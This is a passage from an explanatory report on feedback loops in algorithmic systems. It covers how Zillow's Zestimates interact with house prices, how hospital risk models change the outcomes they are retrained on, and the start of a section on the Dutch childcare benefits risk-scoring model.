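The data cover about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, recorded roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. About 38,500 of these came up for sale and entered the main sample. When a home's Zestimate before listing was 1 per cent higher, its owner asked for 0.733 per cent more, or 0.579 per cent more when only sales within about a month of an update were counted. Buyers responded much less. For a given asking price, a 1 per cent higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.081 per cent. That estimate uses only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require owners to disclose sale prices. Without the June update, it falls to 0.054 per cent and is not statistically significant. The Zestimate had no clear effect on whether a home sold or how quickly.

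Asking and sale prices feed back into Zestimates quickly. Zestimates moved towards the asking price in the first fortnightly snapshot after a home was listed, and towards the sale price as the sale closed. Fu and colleagues also compared homes recorded one day before listing with homes recorded one day after. The coefficient linking the Zestimate to the asking price was 0.539 before and 0.565 after. This increase is small but statistically significant, so Zillow's model reacted to the asking price within a day.

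Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, traced how pricing errors can spread to neighbouring homes in the county around Pittsburgh. Zillow displayed four or five comparable sales for each home, nearly always from the past year, within two kilometres and of homes with between half and twice the floor area. When the average price of those sales rose by 1 per cent, the Zestimate rose by 0.66 to 0.83 per cent. This average alone explained about 96 per cent of the variation in Zestimates.

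### Following a $10,000 error

To see whether errors spread, Fu and colleagues put their measurements into a simulation of 10,000 comparable homes. Its rules are simple enough to work through by hand, for example for a neighbourhood where every Zestimate is $10,000 too high.

If a Zestimate is $10,000 too high, owners who put their homes up for sale ask for $7,330 too much (0.733 × $10,000). Zillow's model treats the higher asking price as evidence of value and adds 0.565 × $7,330, or $4,141, to the Zestimate, leaving it $14,141 too high. Buyers then pay 0.081 × $14,141, or $1,145, too much. For homes not on the market, the new Zestimate is the average of recent sale prices and recent asking prices, with asking prices scaled down by 2 per cent because owners usually ask slightly more than they get. With equal numbers of each, the error in the new Zestimates is the average of $7,186 and $1,145,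 or $4,166.

The gain is therefore about 0.42. After the second turn the error is $1,735, then $723, $301 and $125.

The error fades because buyers pay little attention to the Zestimate, and the asking prices that respond strongly to it make up only part of the next average. Fu and colleagues say instead that the disturbance weakens at every stage because each separate effect is less than 1. Their rules don't quite produce that, since a listed home's Zestimate keeps its old error and adds to it, so the error grows from $10,000 to $14,141. Their second reason is sounder. An error in one home's estimate disappears when Zillow's model averages that home with others whose errors run the other way, so only errors shared across a market remain.

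In the simulation, a shock that raised all Zestimates by an average of 20 per cent pushed up asking and sale prices at once, and both returned to normal after about 60 weekly steps. The recovery was slower than a gain of 0.42 might suggest because, under the simulation's rules, overpriced homes sell slowly and keep their inflated Zestimates until they sell.

The rules also leave out the possibility that a higher asking price itself raises the sale price. In the data, a 1 per cent higher asking price went with a 0.939 per cent higher sale price at the same Zestimate. Much of that link must reflect better homes, whose owners rightly ask for more. If all of it were cause and effect, buyers in the example would overpay by about $8,030 and the gain would be 0.76. The error would still fade, but $2,550 of it would remain after five turns instead of $125.

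If Zillow's algorithm added a new $10,000 error every cycle, instead of making the error once, the total would settle at about $17,100 with a gain of 0.42 and about $41,800 with a gain of 0.76. *Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* (2026), a theoretical paper on asset prices, identifies a possible source of such a recurring error. A home usually goes to the bidder with the highest estimate of its value, so a model that learns from winning bids will tend to overstate what a typical buyer would pay. Publishing the model's estimates could then raise later bids. The paper suggests training on the median of plausible prices or accounting for owners' rejection of low offers.

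### The test in the pandemic

Fu and colleagues then tested whether disturbances fade in real prices. When the US president declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, some homes were already on the market with asking prices set. In some zip codes, those homes sold for more, relative to the asking price, than expected from the previous year's pattern and the homes' features, and in others they sold for less. If the loop prolongs disturbances, prices in the two groups of zip codes should have stayed apart or moved further apart.

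Among homes listed in May and June, asking prices were about 4 per cent higher and sale prices about 5 per cent higher in the zip codes with the positive shock. For homes listed from September onwards, no difference was statistically significant, and by November and December the estimated gap in sale prices had reversed.

The result for the Zestimates is less clear. Before listing, they were 5.6 per cent higher in the first group in March and April, and still 4.0 per cent higher in November and December. The margin of error for the later figure included zero, but it was too wide to show that the gap had closed. Because these markets can't be observed without Zestimates, the test can rule out a strong and lasting loop but can't measure a weak one.

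### Measured error and growing trust

Malik and Manzoor agree that an error in a single price fades. They worry instead about Zillow's measure of its own accuracy, and about the trust that people place in it. In their model, buyers and sellers give the Zestimate a weight α between 0 and 1, which the paper calls their reliance, and on average a home sells for

sale price = (1 − α) × true value + α × Zestimate

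A home's true value is the average price it would fetch if nobody saw a Zestimate. Nobody can observe this value, so a platform compares its estimates with sale prices that the estimates have already influenced. If a home worth $400,000 has a Zestimate of $420,000, the real error is $20,000. The measured error depends on α, the fraction of that gap by which the Zestimate moves the sale price. If α is 0.15, the home sells for $403,000 and the measured error is $17,000. If α is 0.5, it sells for $410,000 and the measured error is $10,000, although the algorithm is no better.

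People then decide how much to rely on the Zestimate by comparing the published error, m, with the typical error in their own valuations, s:

α = s² / (s² + m²)

The published error is m = (1 − α) × m₀, where m₀ is the error the platform measured before anyone saw its estimates. A larger α therefore shrinks the published error, and a smaller published error raises α further. Suppose people's own valuations are typically off by $10,000, and the platform starts with a measured error of $14,100. The algorithm's true error is then about $13,500, since some of the measured error is noise in the sale prices. With these values, the equations give the following results.

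| Reliance on the estimate (α) | Published error of the estimate | Actual error of sale prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $14,100 | $4,100 |
| 33% | $9,400 | $5,300 |
| 53% | $6,700 | $7,400 |
| 69% | $4,300 | $9,500 |
| 84% | $2,200 | $11,400 |
| 95% | $700 | $12,900 |

Buyers and sellers who don't use Zillow's algorithm make different errors in judging a house's value, and most of these cancel out as they learn from one another. If both sides start from the algorithm's estimate, they share its error, and negotiation can't remove it. The algorithm therefore looks steadily more accurate while sale prices move further from what the houses are worth.

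If the platform's first measured error is less than twice people's own error, reliance on the algorithm can settle only at 100 per cent, where the published error is zero. If it is larger, reliance can settle at a lower level. Malik and Manzoor work through the borderline case, in which the algorithm's measured error is $20,000 and people's own error is $10,000. Reliance climbs from 20 per cent to 28 per cent and eventually to 50 per cent, where the published error is $10,000 and the true error is about $18,700. This implies that a better algorithm is more likely to set off the loop, because people have more reason to trust it at the start.

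The gain explains why prices become erratic. In the model, the next Zestimate is the average sale price of comparable homes, so when those homes share an error, the gain equals α, the reliance on Zestimates. At 15 per cent reliance the error soon disappears. At complete reliance the gain is 1 and each sale only repeats the last estimate, so sale prices no longer give the algorithm any information about changing tastes and neighbourhoods. Malik and Manzoor do not predict a general housing bubble, because they assume that errors are as likely to be too low as too high and are unrelated across the market. They accept that overpricing could persist for a time in one part of a city, until sellers who can't find buyers stop trusting the estimates.

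The paper's proposition that reliance also increases the algorithm's true error doesn't follow from its simplified equations, in which the relevant term shrinks as reliance grows. That term is very small, though, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

### Which assumptions Malik and Manzoor checked

Malik and Manzoor checked two of their assumptions on data from the same three cities. The first was that Zillow's estimates depend on recent sales, which they confirmed using the comparable homes near Pittsburgh. The second was that people rely on the Zestimate. They used Zillow's algorithm updates to find homes whose Zestimates had been too high or too low while the homes were on the market, judged by the later version of the algorithm. They matched the two groups on their features and revised values. The groups' Zestimates had been wrong by 7.1 per cent in opposite directions,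 a gap of 14.2 per cent, and their sale prices differed by 2.2 per cent, so reliance was about 15 per cent. It was about 50 per cent for small, cheap homes and 10 per cent for large ones.

The model depends on the assumption that people rely more on Zestimates as the published error falls. Malik and Manzoor report that reliance varied with the width of the price range that Zillow shows beside each Zestimate, which is consistent with this assumption, but they did not track reliance over time. They also assume that people take the published error at face value and that Zillow does nothing to correct it. If sellers understood the loop, they would rely less on Zestimates and the spiral would stop, though the published error would still be somewhat understated. The same would happen if many people ignored Zestimates altogether. Malik and Manzoor say that their evidence supports the components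 of the model but does not confirm its mechanism.

Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021. Over the next three months, the displayed range widened from 22.7 to 24.7 per cent of the home's price, while the average gap between estimate and sale price fell from 4.4 to 3.4 per cent. Zillow may have corrected an overconfident algorithm, or it may have decided to show more cautious ranges for some other reason.

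### Why the two papers differ

The two papers hardly differ on how price errors fade. Fu and colleagues measured fixed responses in 2019 and asked what would happen if these never changed, which makes the gain in the error rule a constant. Malik and Manzoor asked what would happen if the responses grew, so that the loop can increase the gain. A single measurement of 15 per cent can't decide between them, since it could be a stable value or one that is still rising. If it is stable, Malik and Manzoor's equations imply that the published error understates the true one by about 14 per cent, which is a limited flaw.

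In an early version of the other paper, Fu, Jin and Liu suggested that trust moves the opposite way. They proposed that the pandemic shock had faded partly because people adjust their confidence in Zestimates to the prices they observe. That would be a balancing loop, in which people rely on Zestimates less after a run of bad ones.

The papers give conflicting estimates of how strongly sellers respond. In Malik and Manzoor's comparison, asking prices differed by 1.4 per cent between the two groups, which implies a response of about 10 per cent, while Fu and colleagues estimate 73 per cent. The cities were the same and the periods overlapped, so the gap must come largely from the methods. With the lower figure, the gain in the worked example would be only about 0.09.

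Zillow's published error rates allow a rough test of the stronger prediction, that measured error should fall towards zero under complete reliance. Fu and colleagues give Zillow's median error for homes not on the market as 6.9 per cent in March 2022. Firks, in *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, an estate agent's guide, gives 7.20 per cent for August 2026. Over the same period, the median error for homes on the market fell from 1.9 to 1.78 per cent, but those estimates already include the asking price and would be close to the sale price anyway. A national median could conceal a loop in some neighbourhoods, and Zillow changed its algorithm during those years. Even so, the lack of a fall in the off-market error over more than four years is hard to reconcile with a market moving towards complete reliance.

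Better evidence would come from measuring reliance on Zestimates at each algorithm update over many years and checking whether it rises when the published range narrows. Sales of homes whose Zestimates Zillow had hidden at random would also help, because only those prices are free of the estimate's influence. Zillow does hide some Zestimates when owners or agents ask, but these people probably differ from those who don't ask. *The Market Effects of Algorithms* (Raymond, 2025) studies effects on a whole market. It uses the move from paper to digital housing records, which made algorithmic valuation cheaper, as a natural experiment on American house prices.

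### Less accurate estimates in poorer neighbourhoods

An estimate can leave people better off than no estimate would, even if it is wrong and feeds back on itself. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines who gains from Zestimates, which are less accurate in poor neighbourhoods than in rich ones and so might be expected to favour the rich. The paper models how buyers and sellers in Pittsburgh make decisions, fits the model to 4,027 homes listed in 140 neighbourhoods between February and October 2019, and uses it to compare the market with and without Zestimates.

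*New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (INFORMS, 2025) reports that, on average, Zestimates raised sellers' profits by 4.36 per cent and buyers' surplus, the difference between what a home is worth to the buyer and what they pay, by 5.94 per cent. Sellers who were surer of their home's value could wait for a buyer who really wanted it. Poor neighbourhoods gained more than rich ones because people there had less information about home values beforehand. Profits rose by 4.78 per cent in poor neighbourhoods and 4.21 per cent in rich ones, and buyers' surplus rose by 9.09 and 7.26 per cent. Wrong estimates hurt some people, and where the Zestimate was too low, only 44 per cent of sales brought the seller a higher profit.

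Miller notes in a university summary, *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market*, that the study's model leaves out bidding wars and has buyers consider one home at a time. The model also treats the Zestimate as an unbiased signal and does not feed sale prices back into it, so the benefits it finds are for a single round of estimates and sales. These benefits don't contradict Malik and Manzoor's model, in which sellers who don't mind risk always gain from relying on the estimate and only cautious sellers can lose.

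Together, though, the two studies give a reason to watch poorer neighbourhoods. Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 homes sold between 2017 and 2019 and found that people rely more on the Zestimate when other information is harder to process. If this holds where the estimates are also least accurate, the larger errors there also feed back more strongly.

### The end of Zillow's home-buying business

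Zillow also bought and resold homes, using algorithms to decide what to pay, until it closed this business in 2021. According to *Zillow*, a blog post by the software company causaLens, the closure led to layoffs of a quarter of the staff and a $10 billion fall in Zillow's market value.

Zillow's own purchases could have entered the sales data its models learned from, creating a feedback loop. But neither Malik and Manzoor nor Fu and colleagues connect the closure to such a loop, and Malik and Manzoor argue that a company buying hundreds of homes would be well placed to profit from an uncorrected one, because its random gains and losses average out. The causaLens post attributes the closure to models that failed when the market shifted, which is ordinary forecasting error. Its author was selling a rival kind of AI, so the diagnosis deserves some caution, but it fits the business. A company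 that buys a home to resell needs to know its price some months ahead, and even a perfect estimate of today's value does not provide that.

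## Hospital risk models that change the outcomes they predict

A hospital risk model estimates a patient's chance of dying, or of developing a complication such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), within a set time. It learns from the records of earlier patients, with each patient's outcome as the label. Hospitals install these models so that staff will act on the predictions and change what happens to patients. The changed outcomes then go into the records that the next version of the model learns from.

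Staff responses to a forecast of a poor outcome affect what the records show. In a reinforcing loop, staff withhold a treatment that seems futile, which makes the patient more likely to die and the forecast self-fulfilling. In a balancing loop, they treat the patient early and prevent the event, so the forecast looks wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates each loop with a hypothetical example.

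### From 9 per cent to 0

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is a form of life support in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood. It takes a lot of staff and equipment and can cause serious complications. In one example, a hospital therefore does not offer it to patients with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival. The hospital's model, trained on patients from 2015 to 2020, predicts a 9 per cent chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors refuse these patients ECMO from 2020 to 2025 because of the prediction, and the patients die. The hospital then retrains the model on the new records, and the prediction falls to 0 per cent.

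Suppose that 100 of these patients arrived in each period, and that nine survived in the first and none in the second. A model retrained on both periods would estimate survival at 9 in 200, or 4.5 per cent, so even a hospital that kept its old records would continue to refuse these patients ECMO. If better machines meanwhile raised survival with ECMO to 25 per cent, the hospital would not see this in its own records, which is another case of selective observation.

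The new prediction is accurate for patients who don't get ECMO, but doctors need to know the chance of survival with it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Of the second hundred patients, about nine died because of the refusal, and the rest would have died anyway. All hundred records show a refusal followed by a death, so doctors can't learn from them which patients they could have saved.

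The hospital's rule also assumes that a patient with a low chance of survival has little to gain from treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues accept this for some patients, such as those with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a heart transplant. Others, such as stem-cell transplant recipients, may benefit despite a high risk of death. The ECMO hospital is invented, but doctors do ration treatment by prognosis. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) cites the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer. Doctors use this score to avoid giving treatment they expect to be futile to patients with a poor outlook.

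### A model that looks wrong because it worked

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and the steroid hydrocortisone. If the model flags 100 patients and gives each a 40 per cent risk, the hospital expects 40 cases. If treatment prevents half of them, 20 occur. Anyone who compares the forecasts with the outcomes without accounting for treatment will conclude that the model predicts twice the true risk.

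The usual correction is to recalibrate the model, which means adjusting its probabilities until they match the recorded frequencies. The next 100 patients are just as ill, but the model now predicts a risk of 20 per cent for them. If staff treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30 per cent, they will treat none of these 100.

| Group of 100 equally ill patients | Events predicted | Staff treat them? | Events observed |
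|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 40 | Yes | 20 |
| After one recalibration | 20 | No | 40 |
| After two recalibrations | 40 | Yes | 20 |

The correction causes 20 extra events in the second group, and the model is wrong about every group.

If staff increase treatment gradually as the predicted risk rises, the swings die down. Suppose treatment prevents half of the events at a predicted risk of 40 per cent, a quarter at 20 per cent, and so on in proportion. Repeated recalibration then produces predictions of 40, 20, 30, 25, 27.5 and so on, settling near 26.7 per cent. The gain in the error rule is −0.5. The model ends up well calibrated, but the hospital has about 27 events per hundred patients, compared with 20 if it had left the model alone. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem, in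 which an existing score that drives treatment makes its replacement miscalibrated.

A count of 20 events could also mean that the model overestimated the risk and the treatment did nothing. The records would be identical, but in that case recalibration would be right. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore suggest that poor results for a model already in use may partly reflect its success, and mention an outside validation of a widely used commercial sepsis model. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025), a review, reports that in independent testing the Epic Sepsis Model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct.

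Cases that staff prevented after the model flagged them could explain only part of its low detection rate. Of every 100 recorded cases, the model flagged 33 and missed 67. Even if staff had prevented half of the cases it flagged, it would have flagged 66 and missed 67, catching about half of the total.

### Higher accuracy and worse care

Researchers usually judge a risk model by its *discrimination*, or how well it ranks patients. The standard measure is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the predicted outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

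A model's AUC can rise after a hospital starts using it, even if the model harms patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to reduce overtreatment with radiotherapy among people with end-stage cancer. It decides to treat only those expected to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would have helped.

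The example has no figures, but hypothetical ones show the effect. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive with radiotherapy but 20 without it. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the 100 survivors have slow tumours and 60 of the 100 people who die have fast ones, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, patients with fast tumours do not get radiotherapy. Then 60 of the 80 survivors (75 per cent) have slow tumours and 80 of the 120 people who die (66.7 per cent) have fast ones. The AUC, which is the average of these two percentages, rises to 0.71 because 20 more of the patients the model ranked low have died.

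The reverse can also happen. Suppose a hospital that gave no preventive treatment starts giving it to 100 high-risk patients but not to 100 low-risk patients. Without treatment, 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would have a complication. Treatment halves the high-risk group's complications to 20.

| | Radiotherapy only for patients with a good outlook | Preventive treatment for high-risk patients |
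|---|---|---|
| Policy before the model | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
| AUC before | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| AUC after | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Effect on 200 patients | 20 more deaths | 20 fewer complications |

A hospital that kept models whose AUC rose after deployment and withdrew those whose AUC fell would choose wrongly in both cases. A change in AUC is informative only if the hospital also knows the earlier treatment policy and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. Even then, the proof covers only a simple setting with two kinds of patient, an earlier policy that treated everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. High accuracy before deployment did not protect against harm, because the conditions for harm do not depend on it.

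Checking calibration, which researchers do much less often, would have exposed the change. The radiotherapy model forecast 40 survivors among patients with fast-growing tumours, and 20 survived. But a model that improves care also loses its calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities match outcomes both before and after deployment, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for people whom the treatment doesn't affect. A loss of calibration is therefore a reason to find out what happened to patients. If the hospital instead recalibrates the radiotherapy model to predict 20 per cent survival, the model will accurately forecast deaths that the hospital could have avoided.

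### Three simulations with intensive care records

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, estimated how much using a model would damage later models. They simulated the use of models on real records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. When a model correctly predicted deaths, for instance, the simulation changed some of them to survivals, as if staff had acted on the warnings and saved the patients. In an earlier version of the paper, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), between 5 and 75 per cent of correct warnings prevented the event.

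The team set the models to catch 90 per cent of events and measured *specificity*, the share of patients without the event whom a model did not flag. For two models used together, it measured *effective accuracy*, the share of predictions that were both correct and still valid when staff used them. The losses are relative to a model that did not influence care.

| Scenario | What the simulation did | Loss |
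|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Retrained a model that predicts death on data from its own use | 9 to 39% of specificity after one retraining |
| A new model after another | Built a model that predicts death after one for kidney injury had been in use | 8 to 15% of specificity |
| Two models at once | Ran models for kidney injury and death together | 1 to 28% of effective accuracy |

In the Boston data, retraining the model once cut its specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, even though staff prevented only 5 per cent of the deaths it predicted. Of every 100 patients who would survive, it then falsely flagged 73, up from 56. The decline levelled off after two or three rounds of retraining.

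Such a large loss from so few changed labels is surprising, and another assumption may explain part of it. The simulation also changed 1 per cent of the model's correct low-risk predictions into deaths, to represent patients whom staff had neglected. These patients look healthy in the data, so a model that must catch 90 per cent of recorded deaths has to flag many more healthy-looking people. The averages over all the retrainings fit this explanation. Specificity fell by 20 per cent when staff prevented 5 per cent of foreseen deaths and by 31 per cent when they prevented half, while the rate of neglect stayed the same.

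In the second scenario, a model that predicts kidney injury distorts the training data of a new model that predicts death, because preventing a kidney injury can also prevent the death that would have followed. The data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them within 72 hours of a kidney injury. When use of the kidney model prevented 5 per cent of the injuries it predicted, 18 of these deaths disappeared from the data, and at 50 per cent 185 did. The new model's training data then included patients who had the warning signs of death but survived. Its specificity fell from 0.63 to between 0.58 and 0.54, but its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, so developers who checked the AUC alone might miss the problem. They might not even know that the kidney model had been in use. Models for sepsis or pneumonia would remove further deaths from the data in the same way.

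Two models used together can interfere with each other even if neither is retrained. If staff give fluids because of a kidney warning, the patient's blood tests change, and a forecast of death based on the earlier tests is out of date. Out of 23,053 predictions, a simulation counted 118 for kidney injury and 141 for death as invalid when staff acted on 10 per cent of the warnings. When they acted on 75 per cent, the numbers were 5,841 and 6,962. These are high estimates, because the simulation treats any action on one model's warning as invalidating the other's forecast, even if that forecast remains correct. Hospitals could issue new predictions after every change of treatment, but they would have to keep collecting new data.

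Vaid and colleagues also tested two repairs. Adding an input that marked patients treated because of a prediction made the model rely too heavily on that input, and its performance on new patients fell. Removing those patients from the training data left fewer examples of the already rare event. Neither repair fully restored performance, and both require hospitals to record which predictions staff acted on.

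### When false alarms become deaths

Most of the changed labels in these simulations were deaths that became survivals. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, studied the reverse, in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. The doctor trusts the prediction and replaces treatment with palliative care. The patient then dies, so the prediction looks correct in the record.

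For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die in any case, and the model flags them along with 180 of the 900 who would survive, a false alarm rate of 20 per cent. If doctors believe every alarm and all 180 die, the hospital records 280 deaths. Suppose the next model reproduces these records perfectly, and engineers again set it to flag 20 per cent of recorded survivors. It will flag 180 patients like those who died because of the last model, plus 144 of the remaining 720. The true false alarm rate is now 324 in 900, or 36 per cent. It rises to 49 per cent after two updates and 74 per cent after five, although the engineers measure 20 per cent every time.

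The simulation used 31,269 stays at the Boston hospital, about 10 per cent of which ended in death. When doctors trusted the model completely, false alarms kept increasing while the AUC stayed stable, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order and only the cutoff for flagging them moved. A regularly updated model did much better than one that was never updated when there was no feedback, but worse when there was. Updating on only the most recent data, which others had recommended for keeping up with changes in hospital records, was among the worst methods. Scepticism among doctors slowed the growth in false alarms considerably. Dropping every flagged patient before retraining worked best of the practical repairs tested.

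Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, looked for choices that slow the process. Setting the threshold for the best initial score on a common accuracy measure produced a false alarm rate of 19 per cent. Accepting a slightly lower score cut the rate to 9 per cent, and the model performed better on average over the following years. Simpler models were also safer, because complex ones can memorise the false labels. The paper warns that a *silent trial*, in which a hospital runs a model without showing staff its predictions, cannot reveal the problem, because unseen predictions don't change outcomes.

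When doctors overrule a model's false alarms, they protect later versions of the model more than the number of prevented errors suggests. The study compared a model with a 20 per cent false alarm rate, where doctors corrected a random half of the false alarms, with a model that had a 10 per cent rate and no corrections. About the same number of false labels entered the data at the first update in both cases, but the corrected model deteriorated much less. The corrections were spread across all the kinds of patient the model got wrong, so the next version had some accurate examples of each.

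Both papers describe a worst case. They assume that false alarms are the only errors that change outcomes, and most of the results assume that doctors act on every false alarm. The reinforcing loop also occurs only if a prediction of death leads to less care, whereas most warning systems on hospital wards are meant to prompt more care.

### What hospitals have measured

Evidence from working hospitals is scarce, and the studies published so far cover how staff respond to models more than the effects of retraining. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025), a conference poster, comes closest to a direct measurement. It concerns CHARTwatch, a model used since October 2020 to predict which patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. The team followed 100 consecutive alerts with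 surveys and chart reviews. Clinicians described 36 of the alerts as expected, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They took more action after alerts they agreed with, so an alert's effect on the data depends partly on whether staff believe it.

The team then simulated retraining with values based on what it had observed. In the setting closest to CHARTwatch, alerts prevented the outcome in 10 per cent of cases. Each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2 per cent, but the losses added up. This suggests a much slower decline than in the worst-case simulations. However, the estimate comes from 100 alerts at one hospital, and nobody has yet measured the loss in a retrained version of CHARTwatch.

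The poster reports that it may help to remove possibly contaminated patients before retraining, meaning those who had an alert but no bad outcome, since the alert might have saved them. This can introduce a new error. In the blood pressure example, it would remove the 80 flagged patients who stayed well and keep the 20 who didn't. Combined with 100 earlier patients, of whom 40 had the event, the data would show 60 events in 120 patients, or 50 per cent, when the risk without treatment is 40 per cent. Dropping all 100 flagged patients avoids that error but leaves the model with no recent data on the sickest people. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, which is a milder version of the same repair and also reduces the data available to learn from.

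The review that reported the Epic figures also describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. If prompt action caused the whole difference, it changed the recorded outcome of about 3 in every 100 flagged patients. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

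Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 patients with sepsis, comparing those treated before and after two San Diego emergency departments introduced the model. Other changes in care over the same period could have affected this comparison. A December 2025 review, *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management*, finds some evidence that AI warning systems are associated with lower mortality and shorter stays. It cautions that the studies were not randomised and that standards of treatment changed over time.

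### Prediction under a stated treatment

An ordinary risk model forecasts what will happen to a patient under whatever care similar patients have received, so the meaning of its forecasts changes when that care changes. *Prediction under intervention* estimates the outcome under a specified treatment. For the radiotherapy patients, such a model would give 60 per cent survival with or without treatment for slow-growing tumours, and 40 per cent with treatment and 20 per cent without for fast-growing ones. A doctor could see that only patients with fast-growing tumours benefit. The forecasts also stay correct when the treatment policy changes, because they don't depend on who gets treated.

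Both figures are hard to estimate from records in which doctors chose whom to treat. Suppose a hospital has 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill patients, and a drug halves the risk of a complication, from 50 to 25 per cent in severe cases and from 10 to 5 per cent in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. The treated patients have 21 complications per hundred and the untreated patients have 18, so the drug looks harmful.

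*Inverse probability weighting*, one of the standard corrections, gives each patient a weight of 1 divided by the chance of getting the care they got. A treated severe case counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times and a treated mild case 1 / 0.2 = 5 times. The weighted rates are 15 per cent with the drug and 30 per cent without it, the correct figures for all 200 patients. The filter for police records uses the same idea.

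It also has the same weakness. If no transplant patient has received ECMO for five years, the chance of treatment is zero, and weighting can't supply the missing outcomes. The hospital would have to use older records, another hospital's patients or a trial. The correction also needs a record of everything that influenced the doctors' choice. If they judged severity partly by how a patient looked, and nobody wrote that down, the weights will be wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues add that these models ideally need data from randomised trials, and can be so complex that they are hard to run in real time at the bedside.

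### Randomising wards

The most direct test of whether a model helps is a *cluster-randomised trial*, which randomly assigns whole wards, hospitals or teams to work with or without it and compares patients' outcomes. Assigning individual patients would be less reliable, because a doctor who learns from the model's warnings about one patient may apply the lesson to patients assigned to care without it. Since chance decides who uses the model, the comparison avoids the objections to the TREWS and San Diego studies. The trial also measures outcomes rather than accuracy, so the radiotherapy model would fail it.

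Such trials are expensive, partly because they need many patients. Patients on the same ward share staff and routines, so each additional patient on a ward adds less information than a patient elsewhere. With 20 wards of 200 patients and a correlation of 0.02 between patients on the same ward, the standard formula divides the sample size by 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5. The 4,000 patients then provide about as much information as 800 assigned individually.

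A trial can take several years to plan, enrol and analyse, and by then the patients, the treatments or the model may have changed. Balcarcel and colleagues conclude that trials are impractical for models that hospitals update continually. A result from one hospital also may not hold in another. Regulators' plans for approving updates in advance don't make up for the lack of trials, because the monitoring they describe centres on predictive performance, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues.

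The wards without the model would also provide records for retraining that the model has not influenced. A *holdout group*, a set of randomly chosen cases in which staff don't receive the predictions, serves the same purpose. The wards would stop providing these records when the trial ended and every ward got the model.

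## Benefit fraud and debt systems in the Netherlands and Australia

Governments usually pay benefits based on what people declare, and check the declarations later against other records. A check may produce only a suspicion or an estimate, but other offices receive the result and use it to reclaim money, refuse help or withhold a tax refund. Those offices could tell whether a debt is based on payslips or on an estimate if the data came with its *provenance*, a record of its source and the process that produced it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and in Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, this information was lost along the way, and officials treated suspicions and estimates as facts. The errors mainly passed in a chain from one step to the next, although the Dutch system may also have had a feedback loop.

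### The Dutch risk score

The Netherlands reimburses part of the cost of registered childcare, from 33.3 per cent for high earners to 96 per cent for low earners. The tax administration pays the benefit in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards. In 2013 it began using a *risk classification model* to choose which applications and renewals to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, drawing on a 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority.

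The tax administration built the model by comparing past applications that it had classed as correct with those it had classed as incorrect. The model had several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points, which added up to an application's risk score. The more an application resembled earlier incorrect ones, the higher it scored. Low-scoring applications were approved automatically, while those with the highest scores went to an official for review. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected a family. The official could label an application fraudulent but received no information about why it had scored highly.

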